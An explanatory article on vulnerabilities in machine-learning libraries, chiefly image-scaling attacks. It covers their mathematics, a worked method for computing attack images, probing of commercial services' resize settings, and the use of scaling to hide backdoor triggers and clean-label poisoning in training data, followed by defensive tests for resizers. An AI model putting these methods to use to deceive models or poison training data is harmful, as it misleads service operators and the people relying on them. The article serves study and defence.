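# Software vulnerabilities in machine-learning libraries, from image resizing to model loading

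## How an image travels from file to model, and which library code handles it

A machine-learning library is ready-made code for building and running models. Programs that recognise faces or answer questions about photographs use several such libraries. One reads the image file, another shrinks the picture, and another does the model's arithmetic. The people who build these programs write little of this code and may never look at it. A mistake or an overlooked property in the code can let an outsider change the picture the model receives, crash the program, read its memory or take over the machine.

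*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) divides a deep-learning program into three layers. The top layer contains the developer's application and the trained model. The middle layer is a framework, which supplies the parts of a neural network, and the bottom layer contains the packages that parse media files and do basic numerical work. The lower layers were already large in 2017. TensorFlow, Google's framework, had more than 887,000 lines of code and imported 97 Python modules. Caffe, an older framework with about 127,000 lines, depended on 137 other packages.

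### The path of one photograph

Suppose someone uploads a 4,000-by-3,000-pixel JPEG to a service that names the object in a photograph. Everything the service does to the file before the model receives it is *preprocessing*. Preprocessing produces a *tensor*, a multi-dimensional array of numbers, which the model processes with *operators*, library functions such as matrix multiplication. Most of the libraries have a Python interface for programmers, built on native code, which is C, C++ or GPU code compiled into machine instructions.

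| Step | Usual libraries | In Python | In native code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the file | a web server, vLLM | handling of the request | little |
| Decode it to pixels | Pillow, OpenCV, torchvision, TensorFlow; FFmpeg for video | choice of format, some header reading | unpacking of the pixels |
| Convert colour | Pillow, OpenCV | the call | the work on each pixel |
| Resize | Pillow, OpenCV, torchvision, TensorFlow | the call, with size and method | the weighting of pixels |
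| Make and normalise the tensor | torchvision, NumPy, TensorFlow | the order of steps, the constants | the arithmetic |
| Load the model file | PyTorch, TensorFlow | much of the rebuilding of objects | storage of the weights |
| Run the operators | PyTorch, TensorFlow | the order of the layers | nearly all the computing |

Decoding turns compressed bytes into a grid of pixels. Pillow, the usual Python library for images, does this in two stages, described in its *Writing your own image plugin*. It passes the first 16 bytes of the file to a series of Python plugins until one matches, and that plugin reads the width, height and colour type from the header. The pixels stay compressed until the program requests them, and then a decoder, usually a C function, unpacks them. For a JPEG, much of that C code comes from outside Pillow. Pillow's *Building From Source* lists two separate libraries, libjpeg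 and zlib, as required by default.

Other systems decode images with OpenCV, a computer-vision library. According to its documentation, all of OpenCV's algorithms are written in C++, and a script generates Python wrappers for them. Each wrapper converts an array from NumPy, Python's standard package for numerical arrays, into OpenCV's C++ type, calls the C++ function and converts the result back. For video, OpenCV can call FFmpeg, a media library written in C.

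Torchvision, the image library that accompanies the PyTorch framework, can decode a file straight into a tensor. Its Python file is also a wrapper around compiled code. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.io.image* begins by loading a compiled extension that needs libjpeg and libpng. PyTorch's *[DEPRECATED] Decoding and Encoding images* dates the deprecation of these decoders to torchvision 0.29 and names a newer package, TorchCodec, as the successor, so an ordinary upgrade can make a security review of a system's decoder out of date.

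Colour conversion often only reorders the channels. Pillow normally stores them as red, green and blue, and OpenCV as blue, green and red, so a program that uses both has to swap red and blue.

The program then resizes the image because many models accept only one input size. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues list 224×224 pixels for VGG19 and 299×299 for Inception V3 and V4, all older image classifiers. Resizing to 224×224 reduces the photograph's 12 million pixels to 50,176, or about one for every 239. In the versions Quiring and colleagues examined, Caffe resized with OpenCV, PyTorch with Pillow, and TensorFlow with its own code, tf.image. Today, torchvision's resize function runs Pillow's code on a Pillow image and PyTorch's own operator on a tensor. PyTorch's *Transforming images, videos, boxes and more* recommends tensors for speed.

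The sample pipeline on that page also shows the last step, normalising. This step converts each colour value from a whole number between 0 and 255 to a fraction between 0 and 1, then subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a standard deviation. For red, the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so a red value of 200 becomes 0.784 and then 1.31. The model receives 150,528 of these numbers, three for each pixel.

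The model also starts as a file. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's use into loading, inference and training. During loading, the framework reads the file and rebuilds the model in memory. Some files hold only the weights, the numbers the model learned, and others hold whole program objects. During inference, the model computes an answer from its input, here the tensor made from the photograph.

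Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, usually run inside a serving program such as the widely used vLLM. Much of vLLM is Python, but it calls Pillow for images and OpenCV and FFmpeg for video. Anyone who can send vLLM a request can therefore send data to those libraries' native decoders.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and their labels

A *bug* is a mistake that makes a program do something its programmers did not intend. Malheur, a tool that sorts malicious software into families, had a small bug that made it store a value to about 7 significant digits after calculating it to about 16. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) searched for an input that Malheur would group wrongly because of the lost digits, but found none.

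A bug is a *vulnerability* when someone can exploit it to do harm. The CVE Program's *Terminology* counts harm to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can alter it) and availability (whether the system works). NumPy's function for padding arrays went into an endless loop when it received an empty one. Xiao and colleagues made sound files that triggered this loop and hung a sample TensorFlow application for classifying city noises. This is a *denial of service*, in which an attacker makes a system crash or use up its resources so that others cannot use it.

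*Attacker-controlled input* is any data an outsider can choose. In the photograph service, that includes every byte of the upload, even the header fields for width and number of colours. A camera wired directly to the machine gives an attacker less control over the input, though Xiao and colleagues pointed out that someone could tamper with the sensor, or learn how it communicates with a server and send the server false data.

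A *CVE* identifier is a public label for one vulnerability. CVE-2026-22778 is a flaw in vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the attack. When vLLM received an invalid image, Pillow raised an error, and vLLM sent the error text back to the client with a memory address in it. Operating systems randomize the addresses of a program's memory so that attackers can't easily predict them, and the leak reduced the number of guesses needed from about 4 billion to about 8. An attacker who knew the address could then use a malicious video to overflow the memory of a JPEG 2000 decoder and run code on the server. The decoder's flaw is labeled separately as CVE-2025-9951, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* records that the vLLM flaw depends on it.

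*CVSS* scores the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, but NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that it "is not a measure of risk". GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the vLLM flaw 9.8 ("critical" starts at 9.0) because the attack works over a network and needs neither an account nor any action by the victim. However, the flaw does not affect deployments without a video model, according to the same advisory. An operator who serves only text and still images would therefore overestimate the danger by relying on the score alone.

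### Three kinds of flaw

Some library code works as written and still gives the model a different picture from the one people see. The best-studied case is the *image-scaling attack*, in which an attacker alters an image so that it looks like one picture at full size and another after a particular resizer shrinks it. This is possible because some resizers ignore most of the pixels. The attack doesn't cause a crash, and a check for malformed files won't detect it because the altered file is a valid image.

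A *memory error* is a read or write outside the memory a program reserved. OpenCV's reader for BMP images reserved 1,024 bytes for the colour table, enough for 256 colours at four bytes each, and then copied in as many colours as the file's header specified. Python would have stopped with an error, but C++ doesn't check for this unless the programmer writes the check, so the extra data overwrote neighbouring memory. Xiao and colleagues built an image that used this flaw to open a remote shell, a command line on the victim's machine, through a sample classifier that came with Caffe. This kind of attack, in which someone runs their own code on another person's machine over a network, is called *remote code execution*.

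The third danger comes from loaders that run code. Rebuilding program objects from a file is called *deserialisation*. In some formats, such as Python's pickle, the file can contain instructions that the loader carries out, so opening an untrusted model can amount to running an untrusted program.

Adversarial examples differ from all of these because they are inputs with small changes calculated to exploit what a model has learned. The libraries work correctly and the model receives the picture that people see, but it gives the wrong answer. Replacing the model is a rough way to tell an adversarial example from an image-scaling attack. An adversarial example made for one network may fail on another, although some work on both. An image-scaling attack works on any model with the same resizer and input size. Quiring and colleagues note that the attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm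 and the output size. They add that a network immune to adversarial examples would offer no protection, since the shrunken image can be a perfect picture of something else.

Attacks can also be sorted by victim, as Digregorio and colleagues do when they separate attacks on the host machine from attacks on a model's predictions, but an attack that exploits a memory error can fall into both categories. Stevens and colleagues used a corrupted archive to overwrite Malheur's table of measurements in memory, including the rows for files that other people had supplied, and so changed how the tool grouped those files. An adversarial example, by contrast, changes the answer only for the input that carries it. Stevens and colleagues had switched off the random placement of memory for their demonstration, a protection that a real attacker would first have to defeat.

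### The two surveys of 2017

Most research on attacking machine learning in 2017 concerned the models. Stevens and colleagues at the University of Maryland looked for bugs in the surrounding code, especially ones that would produce a wrong answer without any visible failure. They used *fuzzing*, running a program on many generated inputs to find those that make it misbehave. Ordinary fuzzers detect only crashes, so the team suppressed the genuine crashes in OpenCV's image parser and made the program crash deliberately when its face detector found no face. Starting from a portrait, the fuzzer tried 10.1 million altered versions before it produced a valid JPEG that showed the face in Google Photos but that OpenCV rendered incorrectly, detecting no face. The method succeeded in all five trials.

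This result resembles the image-scaling attack because people and the model get different pictures, but here the cause was an ordinary bug that a patch could remove. The team reported seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur, one in the general-purpose library scikit-learn, and one in libarchive, which Malheur used to open compressed files. They exploited all of them except the one that made Malheur lose digits. They also tried a simple defence, opening each image with Pillow first and discarding those that failed. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, Pillow let 7 through, or 0.22% (the paper prints 0.0022%). The face-hiding images also passed because they were valid files.

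Three of the bugs received CVE identifiers, all for crashes or code execution. Bugs that only caused wrong answers received none, and maintainers marked many of them WONTFIX. The CVE Program's current definition of a vulnerability includes harm to integrity, which seems to cover a bug that lets an attacker change a classifier's output.

Xiao and colleagues, from the security company Qihoo 360 and two American universities, examined TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, the predecessor of PyTorch, and listed 15 CVEs. All 15 are in the frameworks' dependencies, although the abstract refers to vulnerabilities in deep-learning frameworks. Eleven are in OpenCV, and the others are in NumPy, a Python module for sound files, and the image libraries libjasper and OpenEXR. Twelve of the 15 are listed as crashes or denial of service. The researchers also demonstrated a more serious attack, a remote shell. They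 suggested that an attacker could overwrite a classifier's answer in memory, but did not test this.

The two papers differ on whether OpenCV's developers accepted the Maryland findings. Xiao and colleagues wrote that the developers had not confirmed them, but Stevens and colleagues had reported that the developers acknowledged three vulnerabilities and planned to address them in later releases. Both teams searched where they expected to find flaws, so neither paper gives a rate of flaws per library.

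Lai, Chen and colleagues later analysed 3,049 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, Caffe, OpenCV, Keras and PyTorch in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024). They drew on the open-source tools themselves as well as CVE entries, so the increase from 15 reflects a wider search and does not measure how much worse the code had become.

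## Why shrinking an image can show the model a different picture

Image-scaling attacks work because many resizers compute the small image from only a fraction of the pixels in the large one. An attacker who knows which pixels the resizer uses can change only those, and if they are sparse enough, people won't notice.

### Shrinking as sampling

When a program shrinks a row of n pixels to n′ pixels, the *scaling ratio* is β = n/n′. To compute each new pixel, the resizer places a weighting window, the *kernel*, over part of the old row, multiplies each old pixel under the window by the weight at that point, and adds the results. It then moves the window β old pixels along to compute the next new pixel. The window is σ old pixels wide.

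Resizing methods differ mainly in their kernels. Nearest-neighbour has a width of σ = 1 and copies the old pixel closest to the centre of the window. Bilinear has σ = 2 and a triangular kernel, whose weight falls from 1 at the centre to 0 one pixel away. Bicubic has σ = 4 and uses a cubic curve. Some libraries keep these widths fixed however much the image shrinks. When β is larger than σ, this leaves gaps between the windows, and the pixels in those gaps don't affect the result.

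Under the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples determine a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. For a picture, this means at least two samples for each repetition of the finest pattern. If a row alternates between black and white pixels, the pattern repeats every two pixels, so the resizer would have to sample every pixel to capture it. If it takes every tenth pixel, starting with a black one, it gets only black pixels, and the small picture shows a solid black row where a person would see grey. This kind of false pattern is called *aliasing*. *Antialiasing* prevents it by averaging neighbouring pixels before sampling, which would make this row grey.

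Quiring and colleagues describe the image-scaling attack as targeted aliasing. The attacker adds a fine pattern whose spacing matches the resizer's steps to the large picture, and only that pattern remains after shrinking.

They also give an upper limit on r, the share of the original pixels that the resizer uses. For square images it is

r ≤ σ² / β²

Each new pixel replaces a block of β × β old pixels, and the kernel covers at most σ × σ of them. (For other shapes, the limit is the product of the horizontal and vertical widths divided by the product of the two ratios.) The following table shows this limit for an image shrunk from 2,240 × 2,240 pixels to 224 × 224, so β = 10.

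| Method, with fixed kernel | σ | Largest share used | Pixels used, out of 5,017,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1/100 = 1% | 50,176 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 4/100 = 4% | 200,704 |
| Bicubic | 4 | 16/100 = 16% | 802,816 |

The attacker usually can't change the kernel width σ, which the library sets, but can increase the scaling ratio β by uploading a larger image. Doubling the side length to 4,480 pixels cuts the share of pixels each algorithm uses to a quarter of what it was, so even bicubic uses at most 4%.

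The share of pixels actually used can be lower than the limit. A triangular kernel has a weight of zero one pixel from its centre, so if the centre falls exactly on an old pixel, both neighbours get no weight and bilinear resizing becomes nearest-neighbour. The same happens with bicubic, whose curve also passes through zero at whole-number distances. In the versions Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV had this property whenever β was an odd whole number, and TensorFlow whenever β was any whole number. At β = 10, the bilinear method in the table would use 4% of the pixels in OpenCV but only 1% in TensorFlow. An attacker can exploit this by first resizing the source picture to a size that gives one of these values of β.

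Quiring and colleagues use a hidden picture of a cat to illustrate how the limit relates to whether people notice the changes, although the limit doesn't specify when they will. At β = 4 and σ = 1, r is at most 6.25%, and the cat is invisible at full size. At σ = 2, the limit rises to 25% and the cat shows through. At σ = 4, the attacker has to change every pixel, and the attack fails. It also fails at σ = 1 if the ratio β is too small. At β = 1.3, the resizer uses up to 59% of the pixels, and the altered file looks like a mixture of both pictures.

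### Twelve pixels shrunk to three

For example, suppose a program shrinks a single row of 12 pixels, numbered 0 to 11, to 3 pixels, so β = 4. Every pixel in the original row has the value 200, a light grey on the scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

OpenCV centres its kernel for new pixel p at (p + 0.5) × β − 0.5. For p = 0, 1 and 2, this gives 1.5, 5.5 and 9.5. A bilinear kernel of fixed width 2 reaches one pixel to either side, so the first window covers pixels 1 and 2, the second covers 5 and 6, and the third covers 9 and 10. All six are half a pixel from a centre and have a weight of 0.5. The attacker sets them to 20, which is nearly black:

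200, 20, 20, 200, 200, 20, 20, 200, 200, 20, 20, 200

The fixed bilinear kernel then computes 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 for each new pixel. The output is a nearly black row, although half of the original pixels are still light grey.

Area averaging takes the unweighted mean of each block of β pixels, here (200 + 20 + 20 + 200) / 4 = 110. This is the altered row's average brightness, which is roughly what a person would see from a distance.

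A third method keeps the triangular shape of the bilinear kernel but widens it by β, from 2 pixels to 8. Pillow does this. The weight now falls to zero four pixels from the centre. For the middle new pixel, centred at 5.5, the weights are as follows:

| Old pixels | Distance from centre | Weight of each | Value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 20 |
| 4 and 7 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 200 |
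| 3 and 8 | 2.5 | 0.375 | 200 |
| 2 and 9 | 3.5 | 0.125 | 20 |

The eight weights add up to 4, and the weighted sum is 2 × (0.875 × 20 + 0.625 × 200 + 0.375 × 200 + 0.125 × 20) = 2 × 220 = 440. The result is 440 / 4 = 110, the same as for area averaging. The two outer pixels are slightly darker, at about 104, because part of their window lies beyond the end of the row and Pillow spreads the weight over the remaining pixels.

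Changing half of a row would leave obvious stripes. But when a picture shrinks in both directions, the attacker has to change only 4 of the 16 pixels in each block at β = 4, and 4 of 100 at β = 10. At β = 10, the fixed bilinear kernel in OpenCV still outputs 20, while area averaging outputs (4 × 20 + 96 × 200) / 100 = 192.8, close to the original 200. A larger source image therefore helps the attack against a fixed kernel but weakens it against area averaging. To make area averaging output 20, an attacker would have to turn at least 90% of the light grey pixels completely black, which would destroy the source picture.

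### Calculating the attack image

Working out the pixels by hand is impractical for a photograph. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the work by treating it as an optimisation problem. S is the source image, the picture people should see. T is the target image, the picture the model should receive. The attacker looks for a change Δ that turns S into the attack image A = S + Δ:

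minimise ‖Δ‖², subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

The expression ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, so minimising it keeps A close to S. The condition keeps the shrunken image close to T. If ε = 1, no pixel of the shrunken image may differ from the same pixel of T by more than one brightness level. Every pixel of A must also stay between 0 and 255.

Xiao and colleagues set ε to 1% of the maximum brightness, or about 2.5 levels. Quiring and colleagues started at 1 level and raised it to as much as 50 for rows or columns that had no solution under the stricter limit.

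The problem is fairly easy to solve because a resizer only computes weighted sums. That makes the conditions linear and the quantity to minimise quadratic, a combination known as a quadratic programme, for which standard solvers exist. For one new pixel whose kernel doesn't overlap any others, it has a simple solution if ε is zero and the brightness limits don't interfere. Each old pixel changes in proportion to its weight:

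change to pixel i = wᵢ × (wanted value − present value) / (sum of the squared weights)

In the row of 12 pixels, the wanted value is 20 and the current value is 200, a difference of −180. The squares of the two 0.5 weights add up to 0.5, so each of those two pixels changes by 0.5 × (−180) / 0.5 = −180, from 200 to 20. Pixels in the gaps have a weight of zero and don't change. Under area averaging, all four pixels in the block have a weight of 0.25, and the same formula lowers each by 180. The attack image would then be an enlarged copy of the target.

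Xiao and colleagues call this the strong form of the attack because the attacker chooses both pictures. In the weak form, the attacker chooses only the target and makes the large image as different from it as possible. Quiring and colleagues set the weak form aside because the large image is meaningless and people would easily notice it.

#### Splitting the problem into columns and rows

The common libraries shrink an image horizontally first and then vertically. Since both steps are weighted sums, two matrices can represent them:

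scale(S + Δ) = L · (S + Δ) · R

If the source has m rows and n columns and the result has m′ rows and n′ columns, L is an m′ × m matrix and R is an n × n′ matrix. L contains the vertical weights and R contains the horizontal weights. In the 12-pixel example, R would have 12 rows and 3 columns, and its middle column would contain 0.5 in the positions for pixels 5 and 6 and zeros elsewhere. The formula is approximate because the library rounds its results to whole numbers.

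An attacker can obtain both matrices without reading the library's code. Xiao and colleagues gave the resizer an image that was black except for a diagonal line of pixels with the value 255. They shrank this image in one direction, divided the output by 255 to get the weights, and adjusted them so that each new pixel's weights added up to 1. When Pillow's bilinear method shrinks four pixels to two, the weights for the first new pixel are 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 and 0. Rounding makes the recovered weights slightly inexact, but Xiao and colleagues found the loss negligible.

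Multiplying by L combines pixels within a column and never mixes different columns. Multiplying by R likewise works within each row. The attacker can therefore solve many small problems instead of one large one, working backwards from the final step of the resizer:

1. Shrink the source horizontally, which gives an intermediate image of m rows and n′ columns.
2. For each column of this image, find the smallest change that makes vertical shrinking produce the matching column of the target.
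3. For each row of the full-size source, find the smallest change that makes horizontal shrinking produce the matching row of the altered intermediate image.
4. Repeat for the red, green and blue channels.

For the 2,240-pixel image, the undivided problem has 5,017,600 unknowns per channel. Dividing it gives 224 column problems and 2,240 row problems, each with 2,240 unknowns. Xiao and colleagues note that the computation needed to solve a quadratic programme grows at least with the square of the number of unknowns. If it grew exactly with the square, dividing the problem would reduce the computation by a factor of about 2,000. They accept a slight loss of precision in return.

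### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the output size, because these settings and the source image's size, which the attacker chooses, determine L and R. The equations don't involve the model.

The output size is often easy to guess because many developers reuse published models and their input sizes. Even a system with its own camera may need to resize its images. Xiao and colleagues found that Nvidia's sample self-driving models take images of 200 × 66 pixels, but none of the cameras Nvidia recommended produced that size.

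If a service hides its resizing settings, an attacker can discover them by sending test images. Xiao and colleagues divided a large white image into four regions and hid a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat, one in each region. Each animal would appear only under one combination of algorithm and size. If the service labeled the image "zebra", it was probably using the settings for the zebra's region. They tried every size from 201 to 300 pixels with three algorithms from each of two libraries, for a total of 600 combinations. At four combinations per image, this took 150 images and a few minutes.

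Other preprocessing can disrupt the attack. Cropping the image before resizing it changes the ratio, so the attacker's pixels are no longer in the right places. Blurring mixes them with their neighbours, and rotation by an arbitrary angle is also likely to break the pattern. Mirroring may make no difference. Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about such a step can often compensate by first applying its inverse to the attack image. However, this requires more knowledge than the two basic settings, and some operations have no inverse.

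How well the target is hidden also depends on the pictures chosen. If the source is only slightly larger than the model's input, resizing skips few pixels, leaving few to preserve the source's appearance. A black target in a white source leaves dark dots that people may notice, even when the image shrinks to the target as intended.

An attacker can also combine the resizing flaw with an attack on the model itself. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) used the resizer to hide the small changes that make an image an adversarial example, which made existing attacks on the model considerably more effective.

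### From a wolf in a sheep picture to a general cause

Some of the researchers who surveyed bugs in machine-learning frameworks in 2017 also published the first paper on this attack, *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017). They made a picture of sheep that measured 672 × 224 pixels. A sample program supplied with Caffe shrank it to 224 × 224, and the GoogleNet model labelled the result "White Wolf". A second sheep picture turned into a lynx, and several handwritten digits turned into different digits.

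The paper explained the effect with a nearest-neighbour resizer that reduces 4 × 4 pixels to 2 × 2. Only four of the 16 pixels determine the output, so the attacker can put anything in the other 12, which the paper called "camouflaging regions". The researchers were still developing software to generate the images automatically. They recommended more robust scaling, such as bicubic, as one defence.

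The 2019 paper supplied the automatic method and cast doubt on that advice. Xiao and colleagues reported successful attack images for the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic methods in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. However, they used the same dimensions as in 2017, with a ratio of 3 in one direction and 1 in the other. According to a later analysis by Quiring and colleagues, bicubic works the same way as nearest-neighbour at these ratios in OpenCV and TensorFlow, so the test probably showed little about bicubic itself. Quiring and colleagues provided better evidence by testing ratios from 2 to 10. The attacks on OpenCV's and TensorFlow's bicubic methods still produced the target picture, and at high ratios most viewers didn't notice the target in the full-size file.

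Xiao and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-recognition services without knowing how they worked. Their test images suggested the following settings:

| Service | Inferred input size | Inferred method |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 227 × 227 | OpenCV bilinear |
| Baidu | 256 × 256 | OpenCV bicubic |
| Aliyun | 224 × 224 | OpenCV bilinear |
| Tencent | 224 × 224 | OpenCV bilinear |

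They then collected 935 photographs from 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals, and cropped them to 800 × 600 pixels. They hid the same picture of a sheep in every one. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely answer for all 935. Azure returned several descriptions and tags for each image, and tagged more than 60% of the images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. All four companies acknowledged the problem. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent were working on a fix when the paper appeared, and Microsoft was discussing possible solutions.

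These figures are strong evidence that the services received the hidden sheep, but they don't establish that people would have missed it. Shrinking an 800 × 600 image to the inferred sizes uses ratios of about 2.3 to 3.6, whereas viewers in Quiring and colleagues' study overlooked most hidden pictures only at ratios above 5. An attacker could have used larger photographs, but Xiao and colleagues didn't report testing them on the cloud services.

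By 2019, researchers could produce attack images and knew that resizers skipped pixels, but they had no general explanation of which resizers were vulnerable. Quiring and colleagues provided one in 2020 by tracing the attack to the relation between the step β and the kernel width σ. Their limit on r applies to any resizer built this way, even if nobody has attacked it yet. A developer can use the limit instead of an attack image to check whether a library skips pixels.

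The same effect now matters to people who build vision-language models. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model fails to recover a hidden message from an image at 512 × 512 pixels but recovers it after the image is shrunk to 64 × 64.

### Hiding changes in training data

The attacks described so far deceive a finished model. An attacker can also alter the pictures used to train a model, which is known as *data poisoning*. People who prepare training data often look through the pictures to catch this, because a wolf labelled "sheep" is an obvious mistake. If the wolf appears only after resizing, the inspector sees a correctly labelled sheep, but the model learns to label wolves as sheep. Xiao and colleagues described this danger in 2019 but had no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

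In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) tested two kinds of poisoning. The first creates a *backdoor*, a hidden response that a particular pattern triggers. They put a small black square in the lower left corner of some training pictures and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The network learned to assign pictures with the square to that class, while still classifying ordinary pictures about as well as before.

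The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a network that takes images of 32 × 32 pixels. When they altered 5% of the training data, the backdoor worked almost every time. Hiding the square with an image-scaling attack didn't reduce the success rate, whether they hid it in the training pictures or only in the pictures they later submitted to the trained network.

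These two ways of hiding the square suit different attackers. A company that trains a network for a customer can alter the training data freely, but may want to hide the square when it uses the backdoor later. An employee who can only add training pictures needs to hide the square from colleagues who inspect the data. That employee could later activate the backdoor without an image-scaling attack, for example by putting the square on a real road sign.

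The second kind, *clean-label poisoning*, leaves every label correct. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify one photograph of a dog as a cat. The attacker blends a faint copy of the dog into many pictures of cats, at 30% strength in this experiment, and keeps the label "cat". The network learns to associate that dog with cats and later misclassifies the unaltered photograph. A person can normally see the faint dog in the training pictures, but an image-scaling attack hides it until the pictures are resized.

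Quiring and Rieck tried this with 50 randomly chosen pairs of classes. Success increased with the number of poisoned pictures, and hiding the blended image lowered it only slightly. Clean-label poisoning was easier to conceal than the black square, whose sharp contrast with its surroundings left unusual noise in one corner. The faint dog was spread over the whole picture and became noise that people couldn't see even on close inspection.

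The experiment favoured the attacker in one respect. The researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 256 × 256 pixels so that the program would have to shrink them by a ratio of 8. TensorFlow's bilinear method copies single pixels at that ratio, so only 1 pixel in 64 affected what the network received. At a ratio that isn't a whole number, the attacker would generally have to change more pixels. On the other hand, the backdoor was deliberately simple, and Quiring and Rieck say they didn't try to reduce the amount of poisoned data it required.

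The researchers also tested whether software could find the altered pictures. Two checks from the 2019 paper shrink an image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. One compares the number of pixels at each brightness, and the other how far pixels of each brightness lie from the centre. Neither check reliably detected the hidden squares, because a square changes too little of the picture. For clean-label poisoning, the brightness count caught 94.5% of altered images while wrongly flagging 1% of normal ones, and the distance check caught 48.2%. The researchers then adjusted the hidden pictures so that their brightness counts resembled those of the source pictures, and detection became much less reliable.

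Three years later, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) presented a better check, which uses the regular spacing that the attack depends on. Changes that repeat every β pixels produce peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly patterns of each fineness appear in the image. In a test with hidden black squares, checking for these peaks correctly classified 89.8% of images, while the older methods classified about 50% correctly, no better than guessing. The new check's accuracy fell to 78.8% when the square had a rainbow pattern.

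An attacker who knew about the frequency check could defeat it. A more robust approach takes the pixels that the resizer uses, reconstructs them from their neighbours, and looks for areas where the reconstruction differs unusually from the original. In the test with black squares, however, its two versions classified only about 76% of images correctly, so someone who relies on detection alone would still miss some poisoned images.

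## Testing an image resizer and choosing a safe one

Testing and securing a resizer takes four steps: finding the function that shrinks the images and the largest scaling ratio it has to handle, measuring which input pixels affect the output, choosing a remedy if many pixels have no effect, and measuring again.

### Finding the function and the ratio

Knowing the framework isn't enough to identify the resizer. In 2020, according to Quiring and colleagues, Keras resized images with Pillow, and DeepLearning4j, a Java framework, used OpenCV. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) mentions a rewritten version of torchvision that called OpenCV for speed. A developer who installed it would have replaced a fairly safe resizer with an unsafe one without changing the model.

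Two programs that share a library may also use different resizing methods. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, PyTorch called Pillow with the bilinear method, but a program that called Pillow directly used nearest-neighbour by default. In torchvision, the resizer depends on whether the image is already a tensor, so swapping two lines of code can change which resizer runs. The reliable way to identify the resizer is to follow one upload through the production code and note every call that changes the image's size, with its options. The code that prepares training images needs the same check, because it may use a different resizer.

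The largest image the service accepts determines the largest ratio. A limit of 8,960 pixels per side and a model input of 224 pixels give β = 40. At that ratio, a fixed bilinear kernel uses at most 0.25% of the pixels. A limit on file size can't replace a limit on dimensions, because compressed files of the same size can contain images of very different dimensions. If the program shrinks images in two stages, each stage has its own ratio and needs its own test.

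### Measuring which pixels matter

Lohn tested TensorFlow's resizer by shrinking a 100 × 100 pixel image to 5 × 5, a ratio of 20. Lohn switched on one pixel of the large image at a time and recorded the brightness of one chosen pixel in the small image. The 10,000 readings form a map of how much each input pixel contributes to that output pixel.

With TensorFlow's default settings, only four pixels contributed, each with a quarter of the weight. With antialiasing on, a wide patch of pixels contributed a little each. The kernels described earlier predict the following results for this test, for an output pixel away from the edge:

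| Resizer, at β = 20 | Input pixels that affect one output pixel | Largest weight of any one |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 100% |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 4 | 25% |
| Area averaging | 400 | 0.25% |
| Bilinear, widened by β | 1,600 | 0.24% |

The first two are unsafe and the last two are safe. Lohn's result also shows why an older report about a library can't replace a test. TensorFlow 1.14 copied a single pixel at whole-number ratios like this one, but Lohn found that four pixels contributed, so the function Lohn tested evidently placed its kernel differently.

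Rounding can spoil the one-pixel test on ordinary 8-bit images. Under area averaging at a ratio of 30, one white pixel raises the output by 255/900, or 0.28 of a brightness level, which rounds to zero. A resizer that uses every pixel would then seem to use none. Switching on a whole column at a time avoids this, because the column raises the output by 255/30 = 8.5 levels. It is also much faster. An image 2,240 pixels wide needs 2,240 runs for its columns and the same number for its rows, compared with 5,017,600 runs for single pixels. This Python function does the columns:

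```python
import numpy as np

def column_weights(resize, n, m):
    # resize takes an n x n array and returns an m x m array
    weights = np.zeros((n, m))
    for i in range(n):
        image = np.zeros((n, n), np.uint8)
        image[:, i] = 255
        weights[i] = resize(image)[m // 2] / 255
    return weights
```

Row i of the result lists the weight of column i in each column of the small image. A row of zeros means the resizer ignores that column. For the reduction from 100 pixels to 5, OpenCV's fixed bilinear kernel should give 0.5 for columns 9, 10, 29, 30, 49, 50, 69, 70, 89 and 90, and zero for the other 90. Area averaging should give about 0.05 for every column. The `resize` argument should be the function used in production, with the same options, wrapped if necessary to accept a grey image.

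A fine checkerboard is a quicker test because it takes only one run. Half the pixels are black and half are white, so a resizer that averages all of them returns an even grey. At a ratio of 9, area averaging gives values of about 126 and 129. OpenCV's fixed-width bilinear kernel copies single pixels at that ratio and returns a checkerboard of pure black and white.

However, an unsafe resizer can pass the checkerboard test. At an even ratio such as 10, OpenCV's bilinear kernel falls between pixels and averages a 2 × 2 square. Each square contains two black and two white pixels, so the output is a perfect grey even though the resizer has used only 4% of the image's pixels. Repeating the test at an odd ratio exposes the flaw.

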